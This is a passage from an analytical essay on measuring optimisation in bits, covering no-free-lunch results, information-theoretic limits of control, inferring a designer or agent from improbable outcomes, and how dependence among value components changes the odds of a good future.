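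As Everitt and colleagues report, Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint later showed that this result holds if and only if any two functions with the same scores in a different arrangement are equally probable. For example, a function whose scores rise smoothly from left to right must be as probable as any scrambled version of it.

This assumption is about problems, whereas the baseline in the argument from bits is about outcomes. Every arrangement of a car's atoms can be equally probable without every way of scoring those arrangements being equally probable. The assumption about scoring is far less plausible, because nearly all scoring functions are random noise in which neighbouring options have unrelated scores. If scores worked that way, a working car would be no more likely to survive the loosening of one screw than a complete reshuffling of its atoms. The theorem therefore shows that if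 a stepwise search succeeds across many problems, those problems must share some structure that the search exploits. It does not show that stepwise search fails on real problems.

Everitt and colleagues make simple functions more probable than complicated ones by giving each function a probability proportional to 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. If the set of options is large enough, there is then a free lunch, meaning that some methods find the maximum in fewer tries on average than others.

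The advantage is limited, because the average number of tries still grows in proportion to the number of options, whatever the method. This is due to needle-in-a-haystack problems, which are hard to search but simple to describe. With about a million options, specifying where the needle is takes 20 bits, plus a fixed number to say that the problem is of this kind. A typical random function with two possible scores takes about a million bits to describe. There are about a million needle problems, each with a probability of roughly one in a million times some constant, so together they keep a fixed share of the total probability however many options there are. On these problems, every method has to try half the options on average.

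The constant could be tiny. In one version of the proof it is about 2^−100 for a search method that takes 100 bits to describe, and Everitt and colleagues consider the result mainly of theoretical interest. Even so, it means a forecaster cannot conclude from the world's simplicity that search will find the good outcomes. Whether partial successes lead to a good outcome depends on the particular standard of goodness and the steps available.

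### What observation adds

A process can also supply bits by looking before it acts. Someone who can force Yudkowsky's switch to "saved" doesn't need to see how it is set. But if they can only flip it, acting without looking leaves the odds at fifty-fifty, whether or not they flip it. If they look first, they can flip it only when necessary and make safety certain, so 1 bit of observation removes 1 bit of uncertainty.

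Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, turned this into a general limit in 2000. They later stated it more precisely in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. Let X be the state of a system before a controller acts, C the controller's action and X′ the state afterwards. Then

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X; C).

The left side is the fall in the system's entropy. B is the largest fall any controller could achieve without observing the state, from any starting distribution. I(X; C) is the mutual information between the state and the action. It is the number of bits by which learning the action would reduce an outsider's uncertainty about the original state, so it measures how much the controller's choice reflects what it observed.

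The proof groups the cases by the action taken. Within a group the action is always the same, so the controller does no better than a blind controller starting from that group's distribution of states. Entropy within the groups therefore falls by at most B on average. Sorting the cases into groups already reduces the average entropy of X by I(X; C). Recombining the groups cannot lower the entropy, so the total fall is at most B + I(X; C).

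Suppose all the states of a system are equally likely at first, and a controller always brings it into a target set that contains 1 in 2^k of them. The system's entropy must then fall by at least k bits, so the limit implies that the controller must have gathered at least k − B bits about the starting state. For the switch that can only be flipped, B is 0 and k is 1, so the controller must gather at least 1 bit about the switch's starting state.

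In some systems, a controller has to observe continually just to keep uncertainty about the system's position from growing. Touchette and Lloyd apply the limit to chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. If the range of possible positions doubles at every step whatever the controller does, the controller must gather at least 1 bit per step to offset the doubling.

The limit concerns how narrow the range of outcomes becomes, not how good they are. A person who looked at the switch and always set it to "destroyed" would reduce its entropy by the same 1 bit. I(X; C) also excludes the controller's knowledge of which states are good. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg have extended Touchette and Lloyd's analysis from entropy to a broader class of cost functions.

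B is easy to misread because it covers every possible starting distribution, not just the actual one. *Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, demonstrates this with a system of 32 states, each labelled by a string of five binary digits. If the controller enters the current state's string, the system moves to 00000. If it enters anything else, the system jumps at random to one of the other 31 states. B is 0 here because a blind controller does best when the starting state is already certain, which leaves no entropy to remove.

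Now suppose the system starts in one of two equally likely states, so its entropy is 1 bit. A controller that sees the state reduces the entropy to 0. A blind controller guesses wrong half the time, and the entropy rises to about 3.5 bits. One bit of observation can therefore lower the final entropy by much more than one bit, in this case about 3.5, compared with acting blindly in the same situation. This is consistent with the theorem, because the controller that sees the state reduces the entropy by only 1 bit from its starting value.

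### How much can one bit unlock?

A password makes the gap far larger. Suppose a control room has a million switches in random positions. A computer will set them in any pattern the operator requests if the request includes the correct 50-bit password. Otherwise, the switches stay as they are.

An operator who has to guess the password has a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance of success, or about one in a quadrillion, so a single attempt lets them determine about a billionth of a bit of the final pattern on average. An operator who has seen the password determines all million bits, so each of the 50 bits observed gives 20,000 bits of control. If the password were only 1 bit, a guess would work half the time, and seeing the password would raise the average from about 500,000 bits to a million.

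So n bits of observation can sometimes produce more than n bits of optimisation, if "optimisation" means how much of the outcome a goal can determine. Touchette and Lloyd's limit still holds in the control room, but it is too loose to be much use there. B includes the case in which the password is known from the start, where a controller can remove a million bits of entropy without observing anything. The limit is therefore at least a million bits, however little the controller observes.

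The million bits come from the operator's request, which has to specify a position for every switch, and from a computer that somebody built to carry out such requests. The password only lets the request through. An observer who counts how much information a process has gained about its surroundings could therefore badly underestimate how precisely it can steer them, particularly when earlier work has produced powerful machinery that a short instruction can activate.

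## Reasoning back from a good result to a selector

Someone walks into a room and finds ten coins in a row on a table, all heads up. Either somebody tossed them or somebody arranged them. Ten tossed coins all land heads with a probability of 1/1,024. This differs from the probability that nobody arranged them, which by Bayes' rule also depends on the prior probability of an arranger and the probability that an arranger would choose all heads.

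Suppose that somebody arranges 1% of such rows, and that a quarter of arrangers choose all heads. The likelihood ratio is then

(1/4) ÷ (1/1,024) = 256,

which is 8 bits of evidence. The odds of an arranger rise from 1 to 99 to 256 to 99, or a probability of about 72%. That leaves a 28% chance that the coins simply fell that way.

The result has 10 bits of improbability under chance but gives only 8 bits of evidence for a selector, because arrangers choose it only a quarter of the time. In general, a result with k bits of improbability under chance and m bits under selection gives k − m bits of evidence for a selector.

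Now suppose the coins show T H T T T H H T H H. Tossing also gives this sequence with probability 1/1,024. If arrangers choose it equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of an arranger stays at 1%. If they choose it less often, that probability falls. For example, if a quarter of arrangers choose all heads, the other 1,023 sequences share the remaining three quarters, so their average likelihood ratio is about 0.75.

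Whether a sequence counts as patternless depends on what arrangers might like. With tails as 0 and heads as 1, this sequence lists every one-digit and two-digit binary number in order: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11. If one arranger in a hundred would choose it for that reason, the likelihood ratio is about 10 and the probability of an arranger rises to 9%.

### The exact result and the tail

Yudkowsky writes that his measure of optimisation power "plugs directly into Bayesian updating", so that highly optimised events are strong evidence for the processes that produce them. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that this repeats the fallacy behind p-values. A p-value is the probability, if only chance is at work, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Optimisation power also uses a "tail" probability, because it counts every outcome at least as good as the actual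 one. Bayes' rule instead uses the probability of the actual outcome under each hypothesis, here chance and an optimising process.

The commenter imagined knowing in advance that any optimiser present would deliver at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result would then rule out an optimiser, even though only 1 blind draw in 1,024 does as well.

*How Not to Detect Design* (Fitelson, Stephens and Sober, 1999) discusses a similar real case. Nicholas Caputo, a New Jersey Democrat, was responsible for deciding which party came first on the ballot, which gives that party an edge. He put the Democrats first in 40 of 41 elections. He said he had drawn the order from an urn that gave both parties the same chance, but the judges did not believe him.

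A fair urn would put the Democrats first at least 40 times with a probability of about 1 in 52 billion, or 35.6 bits. The Democrats weren't first in one year, so Caputo can't have put his own party first every time, but the record strongly supports the hypothesis that he usually did. If he had a 95% chance of putting the Democrats first in each election, the exact sequence has a probability of 0.0064, compared with 1 in 2.2 trillion for the fair urn. That is 33.7 bits of evidence for cheating over the fair urn.

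The sequence does not favour cheating over every innocent procedure. Fitelson and colleagues mention a roulette wheel on which 00 means "Republican" and every other number means "Democrat". On a wheel with 38 numbers, the sequence has a probability of 0.0091, slightly more than under 95% favouritism. The wheel is a poor explanation only because of what we know about how officials behave. Like the sticky dials of the lock, it would favour one result without aiming at it.

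The commenter conceded that Yudkowsky's shortcut might work if an optimiser were equally likely to deliver any number of bits. Suppose its score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 bits. For a continuous outcome space, a score of s bits then gives s − 6.1 bits of evidence for the optimiser. A 10-bit result gives 3.9 bits of evidence, a 50-bit result gives 43.9, and any result below 6.1 bits is evidence against the optimiser. So the shortcut does little harm with very high scores, if the suspected optimiser could plausibly have produced them.

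The two hypotheses could also be compared by tail probability if the evidence were reported as "a score of at least 10 bits", but this leaves out part of what the observer knows and can reverse the conclusion. An optimiser that always delivers 100 bits is certain to fit this description, so the report would give 10 bits of evidence for that optimiser, even though the exact score rules it out.

### When nobody knows the preferences

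The coin example assumed that a quarter of arrangers like all heads. If the observer has no idea what an arranger might want, any sequence is the favourite of some possible arranger and scores the full 10 bits by that arranger's ranking. The economist Robin Hanson raised this problem with Yudkowsky in 2008. He wrote that without a narrow enough prior over preferences, people could explain any behaviour as the optimisation of something, but that this seemed to cause little trouble in practice.

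Yudkowsky's answer relies on message length. A message can describe everything that happened either directly or by first stating a hypothesis and then using it to describe the events. The best hypothesis gives the shortest total message. In an efficient code, an event of probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so saving one bit corresponds to doubling the odds. Positing a mind with certain preferences is worthwhile only if it shortens the description of events by more bits than it takes to state the mind and its preferences.

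A direct description of thirty coin tosses with no visible pattern takes 30 bits. Saying that a mind wanted exactly this string takes slightly more: 30 bits to specify the string and a few to say that there is a mind. But if the next thirty tosses give the same string, the direct description takes 60 bits, while the mind's preference needs stating only once. The hypothesis then saves 30 bits, minus the few needed to say that there is a mind.

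We can count the bits for the ten heads in the same way. Explaining them by chance takes 10 bits. Explaining them by an arranger who prefers all heads takes about 8.6 bits, of which 6.6 are for the arranger, because only 1 row in 100 has one, and 2 are for the preference, because a quarter of arrangers have it. The second explanation is about 1.4 bits shorter, which gives odds of 2.6 to 1 in favour of an arranger, or the 72% found earlier. Yudkowsky calls such a saving an "epistemic profit".

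He also explained to Hanson why these difficulties can usually be overcome. Most things that people usefully call optimisers keep the same preferences long enough to be observed repeatedly, and optimisers of the same kind, such as humans, often have similar preferences. An observer can therefore infer the preferences from some of the evidence and test the inference on the rest. An observer who has only a single good result of an unfamiliar kind cannot do this.

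Explaining a result by a system's preferences has to do more than beat chance, because a simpler mechanical description may do better than either. If a coin always lands heads, "it always lands heads" is a shorter explanation than "it wants to land heads". Yudkowsky thinks that attributing preferences to a system becomes useful when an observer can predict where it will end up but not how it will get there, particularly after a disturbance. For example, a commuter whose train is cancelled may still get to the office by bus, taxi or borrowed bicycle.

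Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison into a calculation. They describe a "device" by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" by the goal it pursues. Each category starts with a probability of one half, which Bayes' rule then updates using the observed behaviour. A falling stone is classified as a device, since the goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. AlphaGo's policy network, which plays the board game Go, is hard to describe as a device because its rule is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but its goal of winning at Go is short to state. A thermostat is a borderline case because its rule and its goal take about equally long to state.

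In the paper's experiments, a triangle moves around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is a device, each move depends on its last move and what is in the cell ahead. If it is an agent, it heads for one of the four balloons, sometimes making mistakes. Suppose it is already moving towards a balloon and takes ten more steps straight at it across empty cells. The paper's formulas give those steps a probability of about 1/44 for an agent and 1/286 for a device, which favours the agent by 6.5 to 1. If there were 100 possible goals instead of four, with no other goal straight ahead, the same steps would favour the device by more than 3 to 1. The behaviour is the same in both cases, so the verdict depends on how many preferences the observer considered possible, as Hanson's objection implies.

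*Discovering Agents* (2022) criticises the use of this approach in simple settings with few possible behaviours, where how easily a goal describes a system is weak evidence of whether it is an agent. The paper's test is whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different consequences. A rock would not, but even a very simple agent might. An observer could apply this test to the coins by turning one over and seeing whether anybody turns it back, and would learn far more from that than from looking at the row.

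Some researchers doubt that behaviour can settle, even in principle, whether a system selects outcomes. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) treats describing a system as an agent as optional, and holds that there are generally many ways to do it. On this view, an observer can still ask which description predicts best, but should not expect a sharp line between things that select outcomes and things that don't.

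Even when a selector clearly exists, its goal may be uncertain. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function (what the person wants) and a planner (which turns wants into behaviour). With a suitable planner, any reward function fits any behaviour. Preferring simple descriptions does not solve the problem, because reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the description. For example, someone who laid out ten coins heads up may have wanted heads and acted sensibly, or wanted tails and chosen the worst possible row.

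Armstrong and Mindermann argue that observation alone does not exclude the second possibility, though nobody takes it seriously for coins. People exclude it by assuming that others are usually competent at simple tasks. An observer who only wants to know whether something selected the result can ignore this difficulty, but it becomes serious when the observer credits the selector with good intentions and relies on them in new circumstances.

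### Arguments for design

One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* joked that it offered the intelligent design movement the new principle that a universe highly optimised for life implies an optimising agent. Arguments for design in biology and cosmology do infer a selector from a result that looks improbable, so the same questions apply to them as to the coins.

The best-known calculation of this kind is probably the astronomer Fred Hoyle's. He put the chance of getting all of life's roughly 2,000 enzymes in a random trial at 1 in 10^40,000, according to *Junkyard tornado*, an encyclopedia article on the argument. That is about 133,000 bits, or 66 bits per enzyme. In a 1983 passage quoted in Ebon Musings' *The Tornado in the Junkyard*, he compared it to the chance that a whirlwind in a junkyard would leave behind a complete Boeing 747, ready to fly.

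Like the argument from bits, Hoyle's argument assumes that good outcomes are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, and it adds up the bits of separate requirements. Its weakness is that it uses a single random trial as the baseline. Talk.Origins Archive's *Index to Creationist Claims* (2004) points out that Hoyle aimed the comparison at the origin of life, and that it is irrelevant to later evolution, which modifies existing structures through cumulative selection. Even for the origin of life, the figure is evidence only against a theory in which all 2,000 enzymes came together at once.

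William Dembski, a prominent advocate of intelligent design, tried to state general rules for detecting it. His "explanatory filter" first asks whether an event is highly probable, in which case it attributes the event to a regularity. If not, and if the event is sufficiently improbable under chance and also fits a suitable independent pattern, the filter rejects chance and accepts design. Dembski later gave a formula for the "specified complexity" of a pattern T, which *Decomposing specified complexity* (2006), a blog post, sets out. One version is

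χ = −log₂[10^120 × φ(T) × P(T|H)].

P(T|H) is the probability of the pattern under the chance hypothesis H. φ(T) is the number of patterns at least as simple to describe as T, and 10^120 is a very generous allowance for the universe's opportunities to produce the event by chance. Dembski infers design if χ is greater than 1.

The factor φ(T) penalises an observer who invents a complicated target after seeing the result, similar to Yudkowsky's penalty for stating a preference. The other factor subtracts a further 399 bits, so a row of coins would need at least 400 heads to qualify. But neither factor measures how probable the pattern would be if somebody had designed it.

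In *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning*, Elliott Sober argues that a low probability under one hypothesis is not evidence against it until the observer knows what the alternatives predict. He borrows an example from the statistician Richard Royall, in which a valet brings one of two urns, the first with 2% white balls and the second with 0.0001%. Drawing a white ball is improbable from either urn, but it favours the first by 20,000 to 1.

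Correct theories also routinely give tiny probabilities to detailed observations. Sober considers 3,800 spins of a fair roulette wheel that land on double zero 100 times, exactly the expected number. The particular sequence of double zeros and other results has an improbability of about 667 bits, but it gives no reason to doubt the wheel. Sober finds the same mistake in Dawkins, an opponent of design, who proposed rejecting any theory that gave the origin of life on Earth a probability below 1 in 10^20, where 10^20 was his upper estimate of the number of suitable planets.

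Dembski defended his approach on the website Metanexus, where he described his patterns as a generalisation of the statistician Ronald Fisher's rejection regions, which are sets of results extreme enough to justify rejecting a chance hypothesis. The second part of his defence, *Another Way to Detect Design?*, argues that his critics need such patterns too, because an observer who compares design with chance computes the probabilities of a composite event, made up of many outcomes, rather than the exact outcome. He is probably right that people often notice a pattern before they think of a designer. That explains where the design hypothesis comes from, but the strength of the evidence still depends on how probable the outcome is under design and under chance, and in Caputo's case both probabilities are easy enough to calculate for the exact sequence.

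For living things, the missing probability is much harder to supply. Sober complains that design advocates describe complex biochemical systems at length and argue that evolution makes them improbable, but do not say how probable design would make them. That would require knowing what the designer wanted and could do. Critics of design can run into the same difficulty, because imperfect organs count against a designer only if the designer would have avoided them. *What Is Wrong with Intelligent Design?* (Sober 2007) finds problems with both the argument from imperfection and the common charge that design is unfalsifiable.

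Fine-tuning arguments in cosmology start from the claim that life would be impossible if some physical constants were slightly different. Careful versions compare the probability of a life-permitting universe with and without a designer, so they avoid the gap in Dembski's filter. Suppose that 1 in 2^100 possible settings permits life, and that a designer would choose a life-permitting setting with a probability of 1 in 1,000. A life-permitting universe is then about 2^90 times more probable with a designer than without one, a ratio of 90 bits. The ratio can therefore be large even if a designer is unlikely to want life.

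But both inputs are made up. Nobody has observed a process that draws physical constants from a range, and nobody has a sample of universe designers whose preferences they could study. If a designer were equally likely to prefer any of the settings, the ratio would be 1, as it was for the patternless coins. Another possible explanation, besides a designer or a single lucky draw, is that there are many universes with different constants. Observers can exist only in those that permit life, so they would find themselves in one even if nobody had chosen it.

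## How the number of value components changes the required bits

Adding up the bits for 2,000 enzymes, as Hoyle did, is correct only if life needs all of them and if having some of them makes the others no more likely. The same conditions apply to adding up the bits for a good future. A good future seems to need health, freedom, friendship, knowledge and much else, but the total number of bits may not be very large if some of these are unnecessary or make others more likely.

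A *value component* is a separate feature that an outcome needs, or benefits from, in being good. A standard is *conjunctive* if an outcome must have every listed component to meet it. In this section, bits measure how improbable it is to meet a standard, not how long a description of the standard would be.

### Adding up the bits

Let A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ be the events that the first, second and nth components are present. By the chain rule of probability,

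P(all n) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁),

where the vertical bar means "given". Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides turns the product into a sum. The bits for a conjunctive standard are therefore the bits for the first component, plus the bits for the second given the first, plus the bits for the third given the first two, and so on. This rule doesn't assume that the components are independent. Listing them in a different order changes what each one adds but leaves the total the same.

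Suppose there are ten components, each with a baseline probability of 1/10. If they are independent, each adds 3.32 bits, so all ten need 33.2 bits, or 1 chance in 10 billion. If they always occur together, the first adds 3.32 bits and the other nine add nothing. The individual probabilities are the same in both cases, but the chance of getting all ten is a billion times higher when they always occur together.

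Components can also need more bits in total than they would if they were independent. The probability of drawing four aces in four cards from a shuffled pack is 1 in 270,725, or 18.0 bits. The first ace takes 3.7 bits, but each ace drawn leaves fewer in the pack, and the last takes 5.6. If the player returned each card and reshuffled, the draws would be independent and four aces would take only 14.8 bits. Similarly, getting one good thing can make another less likely. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay on how hard it would be to reach a very good future, mentions that a future society might let some suffering persist for the sake of autonomy. If two components can't coexist at all, no number of bits is enough to get both.

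The chain rule also shows that the length of a list doesn't by itself determine the number of bits. Suppose good health has a probability of 1/8, which is 3 bits. A forecaster could split it into three parts, each with a probability of 1/2 given the earlier ones, and the total would still be 3 bits. But if the forecaster split it into six parts and gave each a probability of 1/2 out of habit, the total would wrongly rise to 6 bits. This mistake is easy to make when a list counts knowledge, understanding and wisdom separately, because a world with a great deal of one is likely to have the others.

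### Common causes

Components often occur together because something else produces all of them. Suppose that a world is well run with probability 1/2. In a well-run world each of ten components is present with probability 0.9, and in a badly run world with probability 0.1, independently in each case. Each component then has an overall probability of 1/2, just like a fair coin. But the probability of having all ten is

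½ × 0.9¹⁰ + ½ × 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 0.174,

which is 2.5 bits. Ten independent fair coins would need 10 bits to land all heads.

The first component is present with probability 0.5, so it takes 1 bit. Its presence raises the probability that the world is well run from 50% to 90%. The second component is then present with probability 0.82 and adds only 0.29 bits. After a few more components the world is almost certainly well run, and each further one adds about 0.15 bits, because even a well-run world lacks a given component one time in ten.

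So a common cause makes the required bits grow more slowly, but they still grow in proportion to the number of components. The next table covers different strengths of the cause, measured by the correlation between any two components. The correlation is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always occur together.

| Chance of each component if the world is well run / badly run | Correlation | Bits for all 10 | Bits for all 100 |
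|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.04 | 8.3 | 74.7 |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.16 | 6.1 | 52.5 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.36 | 4.2 | 33.2 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.64 | 2.5 | 16.2 |
| 1 / 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With 100 components, a weak correlation of 0.04 makes complete success about 41 million times more probable than it would be if the components were independent. An estimate that multiplies many probabilities is therefore very sensitive to small mistakes about dependence.

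The same common cause also makes complete failure more likely. In the example with 0.9 and 0.1, a world has none of the ten components with probability 0.174, compared with about 0.001 for independent coins. The probability of having exactly five falls from 0.25 to about 0.0015.

Correlations between pairs of components don't determine the total number of bits required. Suppose two fair coin flips determine whether the first two components are present, and the third is present exactly when the flips match. Every pair of components is independent, yet all three occur together with probability 1/4, which is 2 bits instead of the 3 required if all three were independent. If the third component is present exactly when the flips differ, every pair is still independent, but the three never occur together.

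### Standards that allow some failures

A conjunctive standard, which requires every component, is the strictest standard for a given list. Someone might instead call an outcome good if it has at least eight of ten components. If the components are fair and independent, 56 of the 1,024 combinations qualify: 1 with all ten, 10 with nine and 45 with eight. The probability of a good outcome is then 5.5%, or 4.2 bits.

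| Standard, for ten fair components | Bits |
|---|---|
| All ten | 10 |
| At least nine | 6.5 |
| At least eight | 4.2 |
| At least seven | 2.5 |
| At least six | 1.4 |
| At least five | 0.7 |

Allowing a single failure reduces the required bits by more than a third, because any one of the ten components could be the one that fails. With the common cause described earlier, requiring at least eight successes takes 1.1 bits instead of 4.2, because most well-run worlds meet that requirement.

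Relaxing the standard helps less when each component is unlikely. If the ten components are independent and each has a probability of 1/10, getting all ten takes 33.2 bits and getting at least eight takes 21.4. Tolerating two failures saves nearly 12 bits, but the probability of success is still about 1 in 3 million.

"At least eight of ten" also assumes that it doesn't matter which two are missing. *Value is Fragile* argues that it does matter for human values. Besides the dislike of repetition, it gives the examples of a mind that feels as if it has made discoveries and helped friends but has done neither, and a world full of real discoveries with nobody there to experience them, though Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether such a world is possible. He claims that more than one kind of loss would be enough on its own to destroy nearly all the value, but not that every kind would.

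This suggests a mixed standard, with some essential components and some optional ones. If three of the ten fair components are essential and at least five of the other seven must be present, the standard takes 5.1 bits. If there are 100 fair components, with three essential and a majority of the other 97 required, it takes only 4 bits, 3 for the essential components and 1 for the majority. A long list of components can therefore require few bits if few of them are essential. *Value is Fragile* gives two or three vivid examples, which support the existence of several essential components but don't show that there are hundreds.

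### Components that compensate for one another

People often judge an outcome by its total score, so more of one component can make up for less of another. Suppose an outcome gets one point for each of 100 independent components it has, and each is present with probability 1/2. Scoring at least 60 has a probability of 2.8%, or 5.1 bits, and scoring at least 90 takes 55.9 bits. Scoring at least 50 takes only 0.9 bits, but an outcome with 50 points lacks half the components.

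Unequal weights can reduce the bits further, because they can make a list of 100 components behave like a much shorter one. Suppose one component supplies half of the available points and the other 99 share the rest equally. An outcome with the important component almost always reaches 60% of the points, and no outcome can reach 60% without it, so reaching 60% takes about 1 bit, compared with 5.1 with equal weights. Reaching 90% takes 33 bits instead of 56.

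Some components can replace one another completely, and then a longer list makes success easier. Suppose a newcomer to a town meets ten people, each with an independent 1 in 4 chance of becoming a friend. Befriending all ten would take 20 bits, and befriending one particular person would take 2. But if any one friend is enough, the newcomer has a 94% chance of success, so success takes less than 0.1 bits.

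Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future might be the *product* of several relatively independent factors, so that strong factors compensate for a weak one much less than they would in an average. In their toy version, each factor is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average value of the future is about 0.03, and only one future in a thousand exceeds about 0.48. If four factors are 1 and the fifth is 0.1, their product is 0.1, whereas their average is 0.82.

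With the same five factors, the probability of an outcome at least half as good as the 1-in-1,000 outcome depends heavily on how the factors combine. It is about 1.6% (6 bits) when the factors multiply and about 69% (half a bit) when value is their average.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think a multiplicative model is plausible because one flaw can spoil an otherwise excellent future. For instance, a future of happy and free clones would lack diversity. They also point out that individual wealth is distributed roughly as a product of many factors would be. This shows that such distributions occur, but money is a means to other goods, and it doesn't follow that those goods also multiply.

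Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider how bads should count against goods on views where value has an upper limit. Such a view could subtract the bads from the goods before applying the limit, or limit the two separately. Suppose that a utopia around one star is worth half of the maximum, and that an equal amount of suffering is equally bad. A civilisation with utopias around a billion stars would then get almost the maximum value from its goods. If the view limits goods and bads separately, suffering around one star cancels about half of that value, and more utopias can't make up for it because they add almost nothing. If the view subtracts the bads first, suffering around one star in a billion makes practically no difference.

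Suppose each of the billion star systems has an independent one-in-a-million chance of turning out badly. On average, about 1,000 would turn out badly, and ensuring that none did would take about 1,443 bits. On the view that subtracts first, the civilisation would almost certainly come close to the maximum even with those bad systems. The 1,443-bit figure relies heavily on independence, though, since settlers who share laws and a culture would probably avoid or repeat the same mistakes.

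Moorhouse and MacAskill think separate limits are more natural. They find the other view strange because it implies that if a million galaxies of goods exactly balance a million galaxies of bads, adding a utopia around a single star turns a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one. This is a reasonable objection about how to value a very large civilisation, but it doesn't show that goods fail to compensate for bads in smaller cases, such as a happy life with some painful years.

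### Why the bits grow in proportion

An average result takes almost no bits regardless of the number of components, but any fixed share above the average takes more bits as that number grows. The figures below assume fair, independent components.

| Number of components | At least 50% | At least 60% | At least 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 5.1 | 55.9 | 100 |
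| 1,000 | 1.0 | 32.8 | 535.4 | 1,000 |

Suppose a gambler starts with £1 and bets on each component in turn, staking 20% of her money at even odds that it will be present. Her money is multiplied by 1.2 if the component is present and by 0.8 if it isn't. The bets are fair, so on average she still has £1 after any number of bets.

If at least 60 of 100 components are present, she ends with at least 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰ pounds, or about £7.49. The probability of this is at most 1/7.49, or about 13%, because a higher probability would push her average above £1. Getting at least 60 components therefore takes at least 2.9 bits. With 1,000 components, getting at least 600 would multiply her money by at least 7.49¹⁰, so it takes at least 29 bits. At the same 60% threshold, each extra hundred components adds 2.9 bits to the minimum.

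For a standard of 90%, her best stake is 80% of her money each time. The same reasoning then gives at least 53.1 bits for 100 components, close to the exact figure of 55.9. But if only half the components are present, all these strategies lose money, so the argument places no limit on how common average results are.

Hoeffding (1963), in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*, proved a general limit of this kind, which is easier to use because it requires so little information. Let S be the sum of n independent quantities, where the ith always lies between aᵢ and bᵢ, and let E[S] be its expected value. As MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* states it, for any t > 0,

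P(S − E[S] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t² / Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ)²).

For components that score 0 or 1, each range is 1. If the standard exceeds the expected share of components by δ, then t = nδ and meeting the standard takes at least

2nδ² / ln 2 ≈ 2.89 nδ² bits.

For 60 of 100 fair components, δ is 0.1 and the minimum is 2.9 bits. For 90 of 100, δ is 0.4 and the minimum is 46 bits. The formula also works if some components are more probable than others, because it needs only the expected total, not the individual probabilities. If the components have unequal weights, each component's range is its weight, and a few large weights make the minimum much smaller.

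The gambler's method gives a minimum number of bits, and as n grows, the best strategy gives the exact number per component. This follows from a result that the mathematician Harald Cramér published in 1938, available in English as *On a new limit theorem in probability theory* (Cramér 2018). Cramér worked on insurance, where n might be the number of claims a company receives. By the central limit theorem, the total claimed usually differs from its expected value by an amount proportional to √n. He studied the probability of a much worse year, with an excess proportional to n, and found that it shrinks exponentially as n grows.

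If each component has a baseline probability p and the standard requires a share a greater than p, the number of bits per component approaches

a log₂(a/p) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − p)).

The same standard can be almost certain or almost impossible to meet by chance, depending on the baseline p. With p = 1/2, a standard of 60% takes 0.029 bits per component and a standard of 90% takes 0.53. With p = 1/10, a standard of 60% takes 1.08 bits per component, so 100 components would need more than 108 bits. With p = 0.7, getting at least 60 of 100 components right takes only about 0.02 bits in total, because 60% is below the expected share.

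With more components, a smaller percentage-point gain over the average takes the same number of bits, because the standard deviation grows with √n rather than n. Getting at least 60% of 100 components takes 5.1 bits and getting at least 51% of 10,000 takes 5.4, since both are about two standard deviations above the expected number. A civilisation with thousands of independent components would nearly always end up very close to its expected share, so a forecaster who knew that share could predict roughly how well things would go.

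This result relies on Cramér's theorem, which requires very large values to be sufficiently rare. Suppose each component's value exceeds x with probability 1/x², for every x above 1. The average value is 2, but a single enormous component can greatly raise the average by itself. Reaching an average of 3 takes about 10 bits with 1,000 components and about 11 with 2,000, so doubling the number of components adds only one bit. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that some uses of resources may be far more valuable than nearly all others, which would make this case relevant. On their account, however, an ideal future would need to devote most of its resources to those uses.

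The other condition is that the components are independent. With the common cause described above, the probability that a world has at least 90 of 100 components is about 29%, because more than half of well-run worlds do. Reaching that threshold therefore requires 1.8 bits, compared with 55.9 if the components were independent. Insurance claims are correlated in the same way when one flood damages thousands of houses.

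### Which pattern do human goods fit?

Before "a good future has many components" implies "a good future needs many bits", a forecaster needs to know four facts:

- the baseline probability of each component
- how the components depend on one another
- whether they can compensate for one another
- the threshold at which an outcome counts as good.

The components' individual probabilities are sometimes enough to show that few bits are required. If each of ten components has a probability of 0.95, each is missing 5% of the time, so at least one is missing at most 50% of the time. Getting all ten therefore takes at most 1 bit, however the components depend on each other. Friendship might be this likely in futures where people survive in roughly their present form, but freedom probably isn't. Both would be extraordinarily rare in a random arrangement of atoms.

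Health, freedom and friendship plausibly have some causes in common. War can damage all three, and peace and prosperity make all three easier to obtain. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that the main theories of well-being, which equate it with pleasant experience, satisfied preferences or a list of objective goods, currently have similar implications for how to help people, since money, education and health are useful on all of them. But they think this agreement depends on present circumstances. A very advanced civilisation could create beings who live in bliss without knowledge or friends, so goods that occur together today might not do so in the future.

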